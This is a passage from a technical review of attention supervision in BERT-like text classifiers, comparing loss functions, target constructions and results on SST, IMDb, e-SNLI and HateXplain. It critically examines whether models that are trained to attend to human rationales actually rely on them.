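The second term is the explanation loss, and the map it trains, $a$, is the guided attribution. BERT adds a classification token to the start of every text and predicts from that token's final hidden state, so the map is usually the attention from the classification token to the other tokens. The model needs rationales only during training.

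Annotators can highlight words or write an explanation. In one example, the first sentence describes a dog swimming and the second describes a dog sleeping in its bed. An annotator explained that a dog can't sleep while it swims, so the marked words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

### Turning marks into a target

A mark $r_i$ is 1 for a word in the rationale and 0 for any other word, while attention weights are fractions that add up to 1. There are two common ways to convert the marks:

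$$t_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j} \qquad \text{or} \qquad t_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/T)}$$

One way to turn an annotator's marks into target attention weights is to give each marked word a 1 and every other word a 0, then divide by the number of marked words. Another is to apply a softmax to the same 1s and 0s, with a temperature $T$ that is 1 in the plain version. If an annotator marks only "hate" in "I hate this movie", dividing by the count gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The plain softmax gives "hate" 0.475 and each other word 0.175.

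The difference grows with the length of the text. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives a marked word 2.72 times the weight of an unmarked one, however many unmarked words there are. The table shows how much of the target's total weight falls on the rationale. The last two rows use the average lengths that Herrewijnen and colleagues report for SST and IMDb.

| Marked words | Equal weights | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.2 | Divided by count |
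|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 12.5% | 88.7% | 100% |
| 10 of 22 (SST) | 45.5% | 69.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 33 of 489 (IMDb) | 6.7% | 16.4% | 91.5% | 100% |

A model that exactly matched the plain softmax target for the 200-word text would put 87.5% of its attention outside the rationale. Its AUC would still be 1, because every marked word would get more attention than every unmarked one.

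Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, avoid this dilution by tuning the temperature. Before that step, they average the marks of two or three annotators, so a word that everyone marked gets a higher target than a word only one marked. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) uses the same averaging. In posts without a rationale, every word gets the same target weight.

Eilertsen and colleagues compare the attention weights directly with the 0/1 marks. The weights must add up to 1, so they can't match the marks when more than one word is marked. With squared error, the closest valid weights are $1/k$ on each of the $k$ marked words and zero elsewhere, by the same projection that defines sparsemax. Dividing the marks by $k$ first would give the same ideal weights. But expanding the squares shows that, with undivided marks, the pull towards the rationale is $k$ times as strong relative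 to the pull towards even weights.

### Measuring the mismatch

Squared error and absolute error measure the difference between the attention $a_i$ and the target $t_i$ for each word, usually averaged over the words. Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i t_i \log(t_i/a_i)$, mainly penalizes giving too little attention to words with a large target. Mathew and colleagues use cross-entropy, which differs from this divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. Order loss requires every marked word to get more attention than every unmarked one, but doesn't specify the weights.

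These losses have very different sizes. Suppose attention starts out equal over a 200-word text with ten marked words:

| Explanation loss | Target divided by count | Softmax target, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.000475 | 0.000003 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.0095 | 0.00075 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 3.00 | 0.043 |

A classifier guessing between two labels has a task loss of 0.69. If the explanation loss has weight $\lambda = 1$, the squared error from a softmax target would have almost no effect on training, while the divergence from a count target would dominate. In an untrained BERT on IMDb, Herrewijnen and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.0000008 and a divergence of 0.084. They therefore rescale the explanation loss to the initial size of the task loss before choosing $\lambda$. Without rescaling, differences in results between explanation losses at the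 same $\lambda$ partly reflect how strongly each loss supervises the model.

The losses also differ in how strongly they correct a marked word that receives too little attention. Suppose a text has two words, and the marked one has an attention weight of 0.001 and a target of 1. The gradient with respect to that word's score, before the softmax, is 0.999 in size for the divergence but only 0.004 for the summed squared error. Squared error can therefore leave a marked word with too little attention for a long time. In practice, though, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found that squared error worked better than the divergence.

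Herrewijnen and colleagues found that no loss was best overall. The table shows their results for BERT with softmax targets and full training sets. The AUC measures how well attention ranks the marked words.

| Explanation loss | IMDb: AUC | IMDb: F1 | SST: AUC | SST: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Squared error | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Absolute error | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
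| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Order loss | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Every loss brought attention much closer to the rationales on the short SST texts, but only the divergence made a noticeable difference on the long IMDb reviews. The diluted softmax target may be one reason. Another is that Herrewijnen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for the best classification score, which sometimes meant weak supervision. The small gains in F1 are weak evidence for the value of rationales, because randomly chosen words often produced similar gains.

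### Choosing heads and layers

The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a developer has to choose which of the 144 attention maps to train. Stacey and colleagues found that supervising the last layer worked better than supervising earlier ones. They supervised each of its heads separately, ranked them by the resulting accuracy, and then supervised the best three together. This worked better than supervising all 12, perhaps because heads have different functions and training them all to match the same rationales interferes with those functions.

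Herrewijnen and colleagues averaged the heads of the last layer, and found no significant change when they used the best three heads or attention rollout instead. Eilertsen and colleagues trained a single head, the seventh in layer 8, and got similar accuracy and plausibility with any head in layers 6 to 11.

That robustness is convenient, but it makes the heatmap a weaker explanation. If almost any head can learn to reproduce the annotators' marks, a good match does not show that the chosen head matters to the prediction, because the model can still pass information through the other 143 heads and the residual connections.

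### Better accuracy on sentence pairs

Stacey and colleagues wanted to make models more robust rather than produce better heatmaps. Classifiers trained on SNLI learn shortcuts, such as guessing the label from the second sentence alone. They hoped that attention to the words people used in their explanations would discourage such shortcuts. They used e-SNLI, which adds highlights and written explanations to about 550,000 training pairs. Their target for attention was the average of two count targets, one from the highlights and one from the written explanations. The explanation loss was the summed squared error, with $\lambda = 1$.

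The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs. Only the first two test sets come from SNLI. The hard set contains pairs that a model misclassifies when given only the second sentence, and HANS contains pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI, hard pairs | 79.36 | 80.15 |
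| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small but statistically significant except on ANLI. With shuffled targets, SNLI accuracy fell to 89.50%, so the penalty alone did not produce the improvement. DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, gained only 0.1 points, from 92.59% to 92.69%.

Attention changed much more than accuracy. In the ordinary model, the full stop was the most attended token in 18.0% of sentence pairs. With three supervised heads, punctuation's share of attention fell from 14.2% to 7.7%, and the share of nouns rose from 28.1% to 43.5%. Stacey and colleagues also predicted which words annotators had highlighted by applying a threshold to the attention weights. The F1 score for these predictions rose from 49.83 to 69.13 (out of 100) for the second sentence of each pair. For the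 first sentence, it rose to 56.85 from only 0.03, which was so low because the ordinary heads gave that sentence hardly any attention.

These figures show that the heatmaps became more plausible and the models generalized slightly better. Stacey and colleagues did not measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency, so it is unclear whether the predictions depended on the newly highlighted words.

### Supervision, heuristics and sparsity in recurrent models

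Human rationales are expensive to collect. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) compared human supervision with two cheaper alternatives for making heatmaps plausible. They tested bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer on e-SNLI, HateXplain and Yelp reviews with human highlights.

Two alternatives to training on human rationales are an entropy penalty, which needs no rationales, and semi-supervision, which replaces them with a simple rule. The rule gives weight only to nouns, verbs and adjectives, excluding very common words. About 73% of the words annotators highlighted in e-SNLI belong to these classes, as do more than 53% in the other two datasets. On sentence pairs, a word's weight depends on its similarity to the words of the other sentence. On the other tasks, it depends on how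 often annotators highlighted the word, so the method still needs some human rationales there.

For full supervision, training the softmax weights directly did not work. Nguyen and colleagues instead applied a sigmoid to each score before the softmax, which gives values $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 that needn't add up to 1, and compared these with the marks $r_i$ using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i r_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i r_i - \sum_i \beta_i r_i}$$

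The paper calls $J$ the loss, but $J$ is 1 for a perfect match, so the quantity to minimize is presumably $1 - J$. The loss also doesn't fully control the heatmap, because adding the same number to every score changes all the $\beta_i$, and therefore the loss, but not the softmax weights.

Nguyen and colleagues measured plausibility by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which rises when marked words rank higher. Its chance level is the share of marked words in the text. The results below are for one LSTM layer and $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.1.

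| Method | Plausibility | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | Better at a low λ, but only marginally | Deteriorates quickly as λ rises |
| Heuristic rule | Better on Yelp and e-SNLI, little change on HateXplain | Stable |
| Human rationales | Better on all three datasets | Stable on HateXplain and Yelp, worse on e-SNLI |

The entropy penalty can make attention sparse without making it plausible. At $\lambda = 0.06$ on e-SNLI, the model attended to only one word in each sentence of one pair, and in the first sentence that word was "with". The model's F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. The paper is also inconsistent about Yelp. It first describes the penalty as improving plausibility on all three datasets, but later reports no improvement on Yelp.

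The heuristic's rule limits how plausible a model trained on it can become. As $\lambda$ increased, the model's plausibility approached the rule's own AUPRC, which was 0.65 on Yelp and 0.52 on HateXplain. This was enough to beat human supervision on Yelp, where sentiment words explain most labels. A list of frequently marked words helps less with hate speech, because the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

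Supervision reduced accuracy on e-SNLI in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, which contradicts their claim that it can improve plausibility without reducing accuracy. They attribute the loss to the annotation instructions, under which annotators often didn't highlight words that appear in both sentences. The instructions can't be the whole reason, since Stacey and colleagues improved BERT's development-set accuracy by about half a point using only the same highlights.

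The number of LSTM layers mattered more than the choice of method. With three or five layers instead of one, classification improved but attention became less plausible with every method. They suggest that deeper encoders keep the information useful for classification but lose what distinguishes one word from another. Attention assigns weights to hidden states, so it can hardly pick out the marked words if those states no longer identify them. This is consistent with Tutek and Šnajder's finding that shuffling had a smaller effect in deeper networks.

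Nguyen and colleagues found no single plausible attention head in their first experiments with BERT-like models, and they conclude that plausible attention in deep transformers remains doubtful. But later work on hate speech shows that a head that is implausible after ordinary training may still learn to follow human rationales.

### Plausibility and faithfulness in hate speech detection

Mathew and colleagues created HateXplain from about 20,000 posts on Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, they also marked the words that justified the label, about 5.5 per post on average.

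The researchers trained an LSTM-type recurrent model and BERT with and without the explanation loss, using $\lambda = 100$, and measured both plausibility and faithfulness. Token F1 measures the overlap between the words a model highlights and the human rationale. Comprehensiveness is again the drop in the predicted label's probability without the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the drop with only those words. The last row comes from the method of Eilertsen and colleagues.

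| Model | Accuracy, % | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary | 62.1 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, supervised | 62.9 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, ordinary | 69.0 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, supervised | 69.8 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, one supervised head | 69.6 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

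In the recurrent model, supervision made attention far more plausible, hardly changed comprehensiveness, and worsened sufficiency. In BERT, all four explanation scores got worse, including the two for plausibility that the training should have raised. Mathew and colleagues offer no reason. They chose the settings for classification performance, so other settings might have produced better explanations.

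In the models trained on human rationales, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.500 in BERT and 0.343 in the recurrent model. Removing the words with the most attention lowered it by only 0.424 and 0.281, so LIME was better than attention at identifying the words that affected these models' predictions.

Eilertsen and colleagues made BERT's attention follow the rationales. In the head they supervised, token F1 rose from 0.122 without the explanation loss to 0.678 at the highest $\lambda$ they tried, while the classification score stayed about the same. At their chosen setting, 94% of the highlighted tokens were in the human rationale. However, the AUPRC, which is based on the ranking of all words, was slightly below that of the ordinary BERT in the earlier study.

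They describe the explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. Sufficiency improved, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 with ordinary BERT attention to 0.417. In their experiment on Portuguese Instagram comments, supervised attention agreed with human rationales better than LIME or SHAP did for the same kind of BERT model, with a token F1 of 0.745 against 0.670 and 0.683. Yet its comprehensiveness was 0.454, against 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP. The LIME and SHAP scores come from another study, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in comprehensiveness is large.

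One of Eilertsen and colleagues' English examples shows how a supervised heatmap can mislead. A friendly post uses a slur inoffensively, and the model correctly classifies the post as normal. The supervised head nevertheless puts 99.3% of its attention on the slur, the word that most obviously counts against that prediction. They see this as attention to a relevant word, but they apply the explanation loss only to offensive and hateful posts, so the head probably learned to find words that would justify those labels.

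### Learning a map from a frozen classifier

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a second, very small network called ExpNet without changing the classifier, whereas supervised attention changes the classifier it is supposed to explain. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from the last layer of a trained BERT. Each of the 12 heads supplies two, the attention from the classification token to that token and the attention in the opposite direction. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these numbers into the probability that a person would mark the token.

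Because BERT stays frozen, its predictions and accuracy don't change. ExpNet can also work on tasks that have no collected rationales. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third, using HateXplain, the SST film-review excerpts and CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. People annotated the test examples, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the training rationales for SST and CoLA. The table shows token F1 on the task left out of training.

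| Method | SST | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three tasks. On CoLA, however, random words beat all 12 existing methods, so ExpNet's 31% improvement over the best of them is not very informative. Its improvement over random words is 21%, and the 95% confidence interval for its score (0.389 to 0.547) only just excludes the random score.

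The comparison also favours ExpNet because it can vary the number of words it marks from text to text, while the existing methods had to mark a fixed number per dataset. When Mihaila compared the full rankings of words instead, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

Mihaila measured agreement with people but not faithfulness, arguing that faithfulness tests for text are unreliable and that plausibility is the more suitable standard. However, ExpNet learns which attention patterns accompany words that people mark, not which words BERT used. If BERT relied on exclamation marks that annotators had not marked, nothing in ExpNet's training would lead it to highlight them.

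On HateXplain, ExpNet best predicted the words people had marked, with an F1 of 0.503, when it received only the attention from each word to the classification token. But in the last layer, those weights affect only the words' hidden states, which the classifier ignores, so changing them would not change any prediction.

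## Do models with supervised attention rely on the words people marked?

A model can learn to attend to the words in a human rationale without changing how it classifies. Suppose two words contribute to a score, and the model multiplies each word's value by its attention weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and values of 1 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If an annotator marked the first word, supervision pushes the weights towards it, say to 0.8 and 0.2. If the values also change, to 0.25 and 2, the words still contribute 0.2 and 0.4. An attention heatmap would now highlight the first word, even though the second still contributes twice as much to the score.

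To rescale like this, the network has to shrink the values of marked words and enlarge the others, so it must tell them apart, which supervised attention already requires it to learn. Rescaling gets harder as the attention weights on unmarked words approach zero. For example, if the second word's weight were 0.001, it would need a value of 400 to keep its contribution at 0.4.

A transformer can also mix information between words before the supervised layer. Suppose the top layer puts 0.8 of its attention on the position of "dull", which an annotator marked, and 0.2 on the position of "film". If the state at "dull" took 90% of its content from "film" in the layer below, and the state at "film" came entirely from "film", then 92% of what the top layer reads comes from "film" (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92). Pruthi and colleagues had already shown in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*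 (2020) that training can turn attention away from words a model still uses.

### Agreement with other attribution methods

If supervision makes a model rely on the marked words, feature attribution methods not used in training should also rank those words higher. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* with BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer they trained on SST. They supervised the last layer's attention from the classification token, averaged over heads, with absolute error as the explanation loss and $\lambda = 1$.

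The SST rationales come only indirectly from people, who rated the sentiment of individual phrases but didn't mark any as reasons for a label. An algorithm then selected roughly the smallest phrases with stronger sentiment than any of their parts.

The table shows how well each method's scores rank the rationale words, measured by AUC out of 100, where 50 is chance. The main results are averages over 15 training runs. Besides attention, rollout and gradient times input, the table includes two methods that follow information through all the layers. ALTI estimates how much each position contributes to every other position in a layer and combines these estimates across layers. DecompX splits every hidden state into parts belonging to different input words, and the version here follows these parts through to the label scores.

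| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Attention, λ = 1 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Rollout, λ = 1 | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Attention, explanation loss only | 89.0 | 29.6 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 52.0 |
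| Rollout, explanation loss only | 81.1 | 89.4 | 72.9 | 88.2 | 77.1 |

With $\lambda = 1$, supervision raised attention's agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, while agreement for gradient times input and DecompX hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the attention heatmap became more plausible mostly because it became less faithful.

The exception is ALTI, which rose by 5.5 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs. With 15 runs of each model, this rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But ALTI may partly reflect the supervised attention itself. When the researchers trained a model only to match its attention to the rationales, without any labels, ALTI's agreement reached 78.2 while DecompX's fell to 52.0. That model had not learned to classify reviews, so its high ALTI score can't mean that it used the marked words to choose the right label.

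The explanation loss may have been easy to satisfy without changing the model much. Ferreira and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by 100 and applied another softmax before comparing them with the target. If a marked word has a weight of 0.06 and an unmarked one 0.02, this step makes the marked word's weight about 55 times the unmarked word's. The loss can therefore be low even when the raw weights differ little, and the network needs only modest rescaling to compensate.

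### Forcing the whole network to follow the rationale

Supervising attention rollout should make it harder for a model to mix in other words below the top layer, because rollout follows the weights through every layer. In the "dull film" example, rollout would give "film" 92% and "dull" 8%, so the loss would also correct the lower layer. But rollout doesn't account for the size of the values, so the model could still rescale them to satisfy the loss without relying on the marked words.

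With $\lambda = 1$, this supervision had almost no effect. Rollout's agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The explanation loss stayed at 0.064, although training on that loss alone could reduce it to 0.032. Matching the rationales as well as possible would therefore have lowered the total loss by only 0.032, about as much as raising the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.93.

To rule out this kind of neglect, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the fixed $\lambda$ with a limit:

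$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}} \le b$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they had reached by training on that loss alone. Constraining top-layer attention still had little effect on gradient times input and DecompX. Constraining rollout raised agreement for every method, for example to 67.6 for gradient times input and 87.9 for ALTI.

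This is the best evidence in the study that supervision can change which words a model uses. It is also a positive control, showing that the attribution methods can detect such a change. But the model became less accurate, with lower macro F1 scores on SST and four other review datasets.

| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
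| Attention, constrained | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |

Ferreira and colleagues infer that relying on plausible words does not make a classifier more robust. However, their result doesn't show that such reliance specifically harms robustness, because the constrained model became a worse classifier overall. It lost 3.25 points on SST, its own domain, and between 1.45 and 2.45 points elsewhere.

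They suggest two reasons for the loss. The rationales may leave out words that help predict the label, and the constraint forces the network to combine information in a particular way, which may not suit the task. Both could apply here. If the algorithm that built the SST rationales left out a word that changes the meaning of a phrase, a model that obeyed the constraint would have trouble using that word.

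Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 produced the same trade-off. A large enough $\lambda$ brought the explanation loss to its lowest value but raised the classification loss, more with rollout than with attention.

The version with ordinary attention supervision and $\lambda = 1$ did score slightly better on other datasets, with F1 rising from 94.41 to 95.09 on Yelp and from 91.20 to 91.87 on IMDb. Part of this gain came from avoiding a few unusually bad training runs. To see whether greater plausibility explained it, the researchers also measured agreement on 50 Yelp reviews, using rationales that a language model drafted and they corrected. Supervision raised attention's agreement with these rationales from 51.9 to 69.7, but agreement for gradient times input fell slightly, from 51.5 to 50.7. Models with more plausible attributions also didn't classify the new datasets better. The supervision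 may help a model generalize, but these results give little reason to think it does so by making the model rely more on the rationale.

### Random words as a control

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested whether attention supervision has to target meaningful words. For each training text, they randomly chose as many words as people had marked, avoiding the marked words where possible. They trained BERT and DeBERTa with these random targets instead of the human rationales. If the content of the rationales causes the improvement, the random targets should not help.

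Models with supervised attention often relied on the words people marked. The table gives BERT's F1 on IMDb for training sets of different sizes. The two supervised columns average the results for squared error, absolute error, Kullback–Leibler divergence and order loss.

| Training reviews | No supervision | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
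| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Averaged across losses, human rationales have some advantage with the smallest training sets, where a model has few examples to learn which words matter from. With 500 reviews, random words do nearly as well, but the results differ widely between losses. With absolute error, random words gave 0.92 and human rationales 0.81, while with squared error, random words gave 0.80 and human rationales 0.92. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

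The comparison with unsupervised models is also uneven, because the researchers tuned the learning rates separately. For 100 SST excerpts, tuning resulted in a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ for the ordinary model, so low that it can hardly have learned anything, and rates hundreds of times higher for the supervised ones. Some of the apparent benefit of supervision may therefore come from better training settings. The published HateXplain results for BERT don't help settle this, because they are identical to the SST results, probably due to a copying error.

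Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention supervision acts as noise that makes the training data harder to memorize. They tested this on texts with shuffled labels, where a model can only lower its training loss by memorizing. BERT began to memorize after about 100 training steps when trained without supervision, but not when trained with it. The loss curves for human and random attention targets looked alike.

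In a further control, pushing attention towards equal weights gave about the same F1 as no supervision, which supports this explanation. A model can easily learn to produce equal weights on every text, but it cannot predict from the text which words a random draw will select, so the random target keeps disturbing the training.

Shuffled targets did not help in Stacey and colleagues' experiments on sentence pairs, so noise can't explain every gain from supervised attention. Their training set was large, so there was less memorizing for noise to prevent. Random targets are a useful control in any such study, because a gain over ordinary training does not by itself show that the marked words helped.

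### Planted punctuation

Many words in a film review usually show its sentiment, so a model can classify it correctly using either the marked words or others. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore built a dataset with an obvious shortcut outside the marked words. They changed the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 IMDb reviews. In the positive reviews they changed, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark, and in the negative ones they replaced every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark.

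They then tested the models on three sets of reviews, one with the same planted punctuation, one with it reversed, and one with the original punctuation. The random control words never included exclamation or question marks. The table gives BERT's results with squared error after training on reviews of which 75% had planted punctuation. The last two columns show how well attention and SHAP ranked the marked words.

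| Supervision | F1: planted | F1: original | F1: reversed | AUC: attention | AUC: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Human rationales | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random words | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On reviews with their original punctuation, supervising attention with human rationales raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.83. Supervising it with random words also directed attention away from the planted marks, but raised F1 only to 0.57. Steering attention away from the shortcut was therefore not enough, and the model also needed supervision on which words to use.

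Human rationales also beat random words with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.82 against 0.62) and absolute error (0.78 against 0.43). With order loss, random words did as well, at 0.77 against 0.76. Order loss pushes the model to give the planted punctuation less attention than every selected word. This may have weakened the shortcut no matter which words the researchers selected.

Supervision seems to have taught the model to use the words in addition to the punctuation shortcut. On the reversed reviews, the model with human rationales had an F1 of 0.01, which means it still followed the punctuation almost every time it was present. Suppose the punctuation adds 6 to the logit of the label it signals, and the words add 2 to the logit of the correct label. The model is then right on the original reviews, where only the words count, but wrong on the reversed ones, where the correct label's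 logit is 4 lower than the wrong label's.

With weaker shortcuts, the model did improve on the reversed reviews. When a quarter of the training reviews had planted punctuation, its F1 on the reversed reviews was 0.07 without supervision, 0.09 with random words and 0.27 with human rationales. DeBERTa relied less on the shortcut from the start. In the 75% condition with absolute error, its F1 on the reversed reviews was 0.05 without supervision, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human rationales.

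It is hard to judge how stable these gains are because the variation between the three runs on the original reviews is unknown. For every model, the standard deviation published for those reviews is the same as the one for the planted reviews, which suggests another copying error.

### Why did SHAP miss the change?

SHAP estimates how much each word affects the prediction by hiding it together with different combinations of other words. In the planted experiment, SHAP's agreement with the rationales rose only from 0.54 to 0.55, while F1 on the original reviews rose by 0.28. On the unmodified SST data, supervision with the Kullback–Leibler divergence had greatly improved attention's agreement with the rationales, but SHAP's agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

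Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that supervision may change the decision process only slightly, or that SHAP may fail to detect the change. The first explanation is hard to defend in the planted experiment, because a model that barely did better than guessing became a fairly good classifier of ordinary reviews.

SHAP itself may be part of the problem. The version they used hides groups of neighbouring words and estimates the scores from a limited number of these combinations. In a review of several hundred words, this can give a decisive word and its neighbours similar scores.

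But the larger problem is probably the inference from SHAP's AUC. An average IMDb review has 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. Suppose a model bases its prediction entirely on five of the marked words and every other token has no effect. The five words outrank all the unmarked ones, and the other 28 marked words tie with them. The AUC is then

$$\frac{5}{33}\times 1 + \frac{28}{33}\times 0.5 = 0.58$$

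If the marked words had no more effect on a model than the other words, its AUC would be 0.5. If the model then came to rely entirely on five of the marked words, its AUC would rise by only 0.08. This case is realistic because annotators often mark whole phrases, including words that carry no sentiment by themselves. Variation between runs and among the 100 test texts that the researchers used for SHAP could easily hide a smaller change in reliance.

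The SHAP scores can also change without changing the AUC, which only measures how well they agree with the rationales. Comparing the two models' scores directly could show whether they use their input differently. A simpler test would be to restore the original punctuation in planted reviews and measure how far each model's prediction moves, then do the same after deleting the marked words.

The null result of Ferreira and colleagues is more convincing, because several methods gave the same result and the constrained rollout model showed that those methods' scores could change. But it applies to a different situation, because their SST training data contained no planted shortcut. The model could do well by relying on its usual words, so training put little pressure on it to change.

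The strength of the supervision also differed. Ferreira and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ without rescaling the explanation loss, while Herrewijnen and colleagues scaled it to match the classification loss. For absolute error on SST, this meant multiplying it by about 318 before applying $\lambda$. The same $\lambda$ therefore means different things in the two studies. Their settings are also not directly comparable because the targets and the treatment of the attention weights differed.

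In the experiments with half of the reviews planted, raising $\lambda$ improved F1 on the reversed reviews when the target was a human rationale. Weak supervision may thus let the model match the heatmap while keeping its old method, while strong supervision can change the method. Tuning $\lambda$ for the best classification score, as in both studies' main experiments, tends to favour the weaker setting when the two goals conflict.

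### Can models predict from the marked words alone?

Sufficiency tests the marked words without an attribution method. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applied it to human rationales. It is calculated as $p(x) - p(r)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives the correct label when it sees the whole text, and $p(r)$ is the probability when it sees only the marked words. If the model relies on the marked words, the difference should be close to 0. In one film review, the model gave the positive label a higher probability from the words "the greatest family-oriented" than from the full sentence, so sufficiency was negative.

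They used six datasets to create 14 versions of tasks, including hate speech detection, sentence-pair tasks and deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. For each version, they trained four small transformers three times, with and without supervision of the last layer's attention. Two of the transformers, BERT and ModernBERT, process text in both directions, while the other two, Pythia and GPT-Neo, process it from left to right.

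Supervising attention raised average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The improvement was consistent, judging by the lower end of the confidence interval, in only 10 of them, five of which involved BERT. The clearest success was on arguments about topics missing from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, it rose by 1%. On new topics, ModernBERT didn't benefit and Pythia's F1 fell by 7%.

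The largest relative gain needs more caution because it comes from a lower starting score rather than a better final model. ModernBERT's F1 on HateXplain rose by 22% when the rationale included every word that any annotator had marked, and by 14% when it included only words that all of them had marked. Kamp and colleagues take the overall pattern on HateXplain as a sign that disputed words help. But the unsupervised models had different F1 scores, 0.499 and 0.547, although they should be equivalent because both versions use the same texts and labels. The supervised models scored about 0.61 with all the marked words and 0.62 with only the agreed ones.

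Kamp and colleagues also checked whether supervision brought sufficiency closer to 0 in BERT and Pythia, as it should if the models had learned to rely on the rationales. Instead, the values for the supervised models were further from 0, more variable, or both. This result agrees with the attribution results of Ferreira and colleagues, but comes from a test that uses neither gradients nor attention. Like other deletion tests, it relies on unnatural texts.

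Their main hypothesis was that supervision would help most where the rationales were already sufficient. Across six tasks, the correlation for BERT pointed in that direction but was far from significant (−0.49, p = 0.33). Contrary to their expectation, more predictions on individual texts were correct where sufficiency was high. For BERT on new topics, they describe a clear threshold, with predictions always correct when sufficiency was above 0.5 and always wrong when it was below −0.5.

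That threshold follows from the definition. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $p(x) - p(r)$ can exceed 0.5 only if $p(x)$ does, and with two labels the model's prediction is then correct. Likewise, the difference can fall below −0.5 only if $p(x)$ is below 0.5. The link between high sufficiency scores and correct predictions is therefore partly built into the measure, and is weak evidence of how the model combines the rationale with its context.

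Sufficiency was also the measure that improved when Eilertsen and colleagues supervised a single BERT head. Since that head highlighted almost only words from the human rationale, they were in effect testing whether the words people mark are enough to classify a post. Those words may well be enough, even if the model uses other words when it is given the whole post.
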